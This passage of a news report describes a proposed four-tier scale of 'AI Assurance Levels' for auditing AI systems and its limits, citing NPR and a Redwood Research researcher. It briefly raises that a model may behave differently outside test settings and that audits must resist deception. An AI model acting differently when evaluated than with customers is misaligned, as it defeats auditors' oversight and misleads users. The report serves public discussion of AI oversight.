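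The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest involves a time-limited audit of one system, and the highest involves continuous verification that should hold up even if someone tries to deceive the auditor. The levels address a problem with all the current arrangements, under which "independently assessed" can describe both six days on site and months with the access an employee has. A company could publish its level without revealing the confidential material behind it.

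A scale doesn't solve the problem of who chooses and pays the auditor. It also depends on auditors having enough skill and staff to reach the higher levels. NPR found that both AI companies and outside evaluators consider the science of evaluation far from sufficient. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to learn how a model will behave outside the settings of a test. An auditor can verify that a developer ran a test and reported it accurately, but the test may still be a poor guide to how the model will behave for customers.
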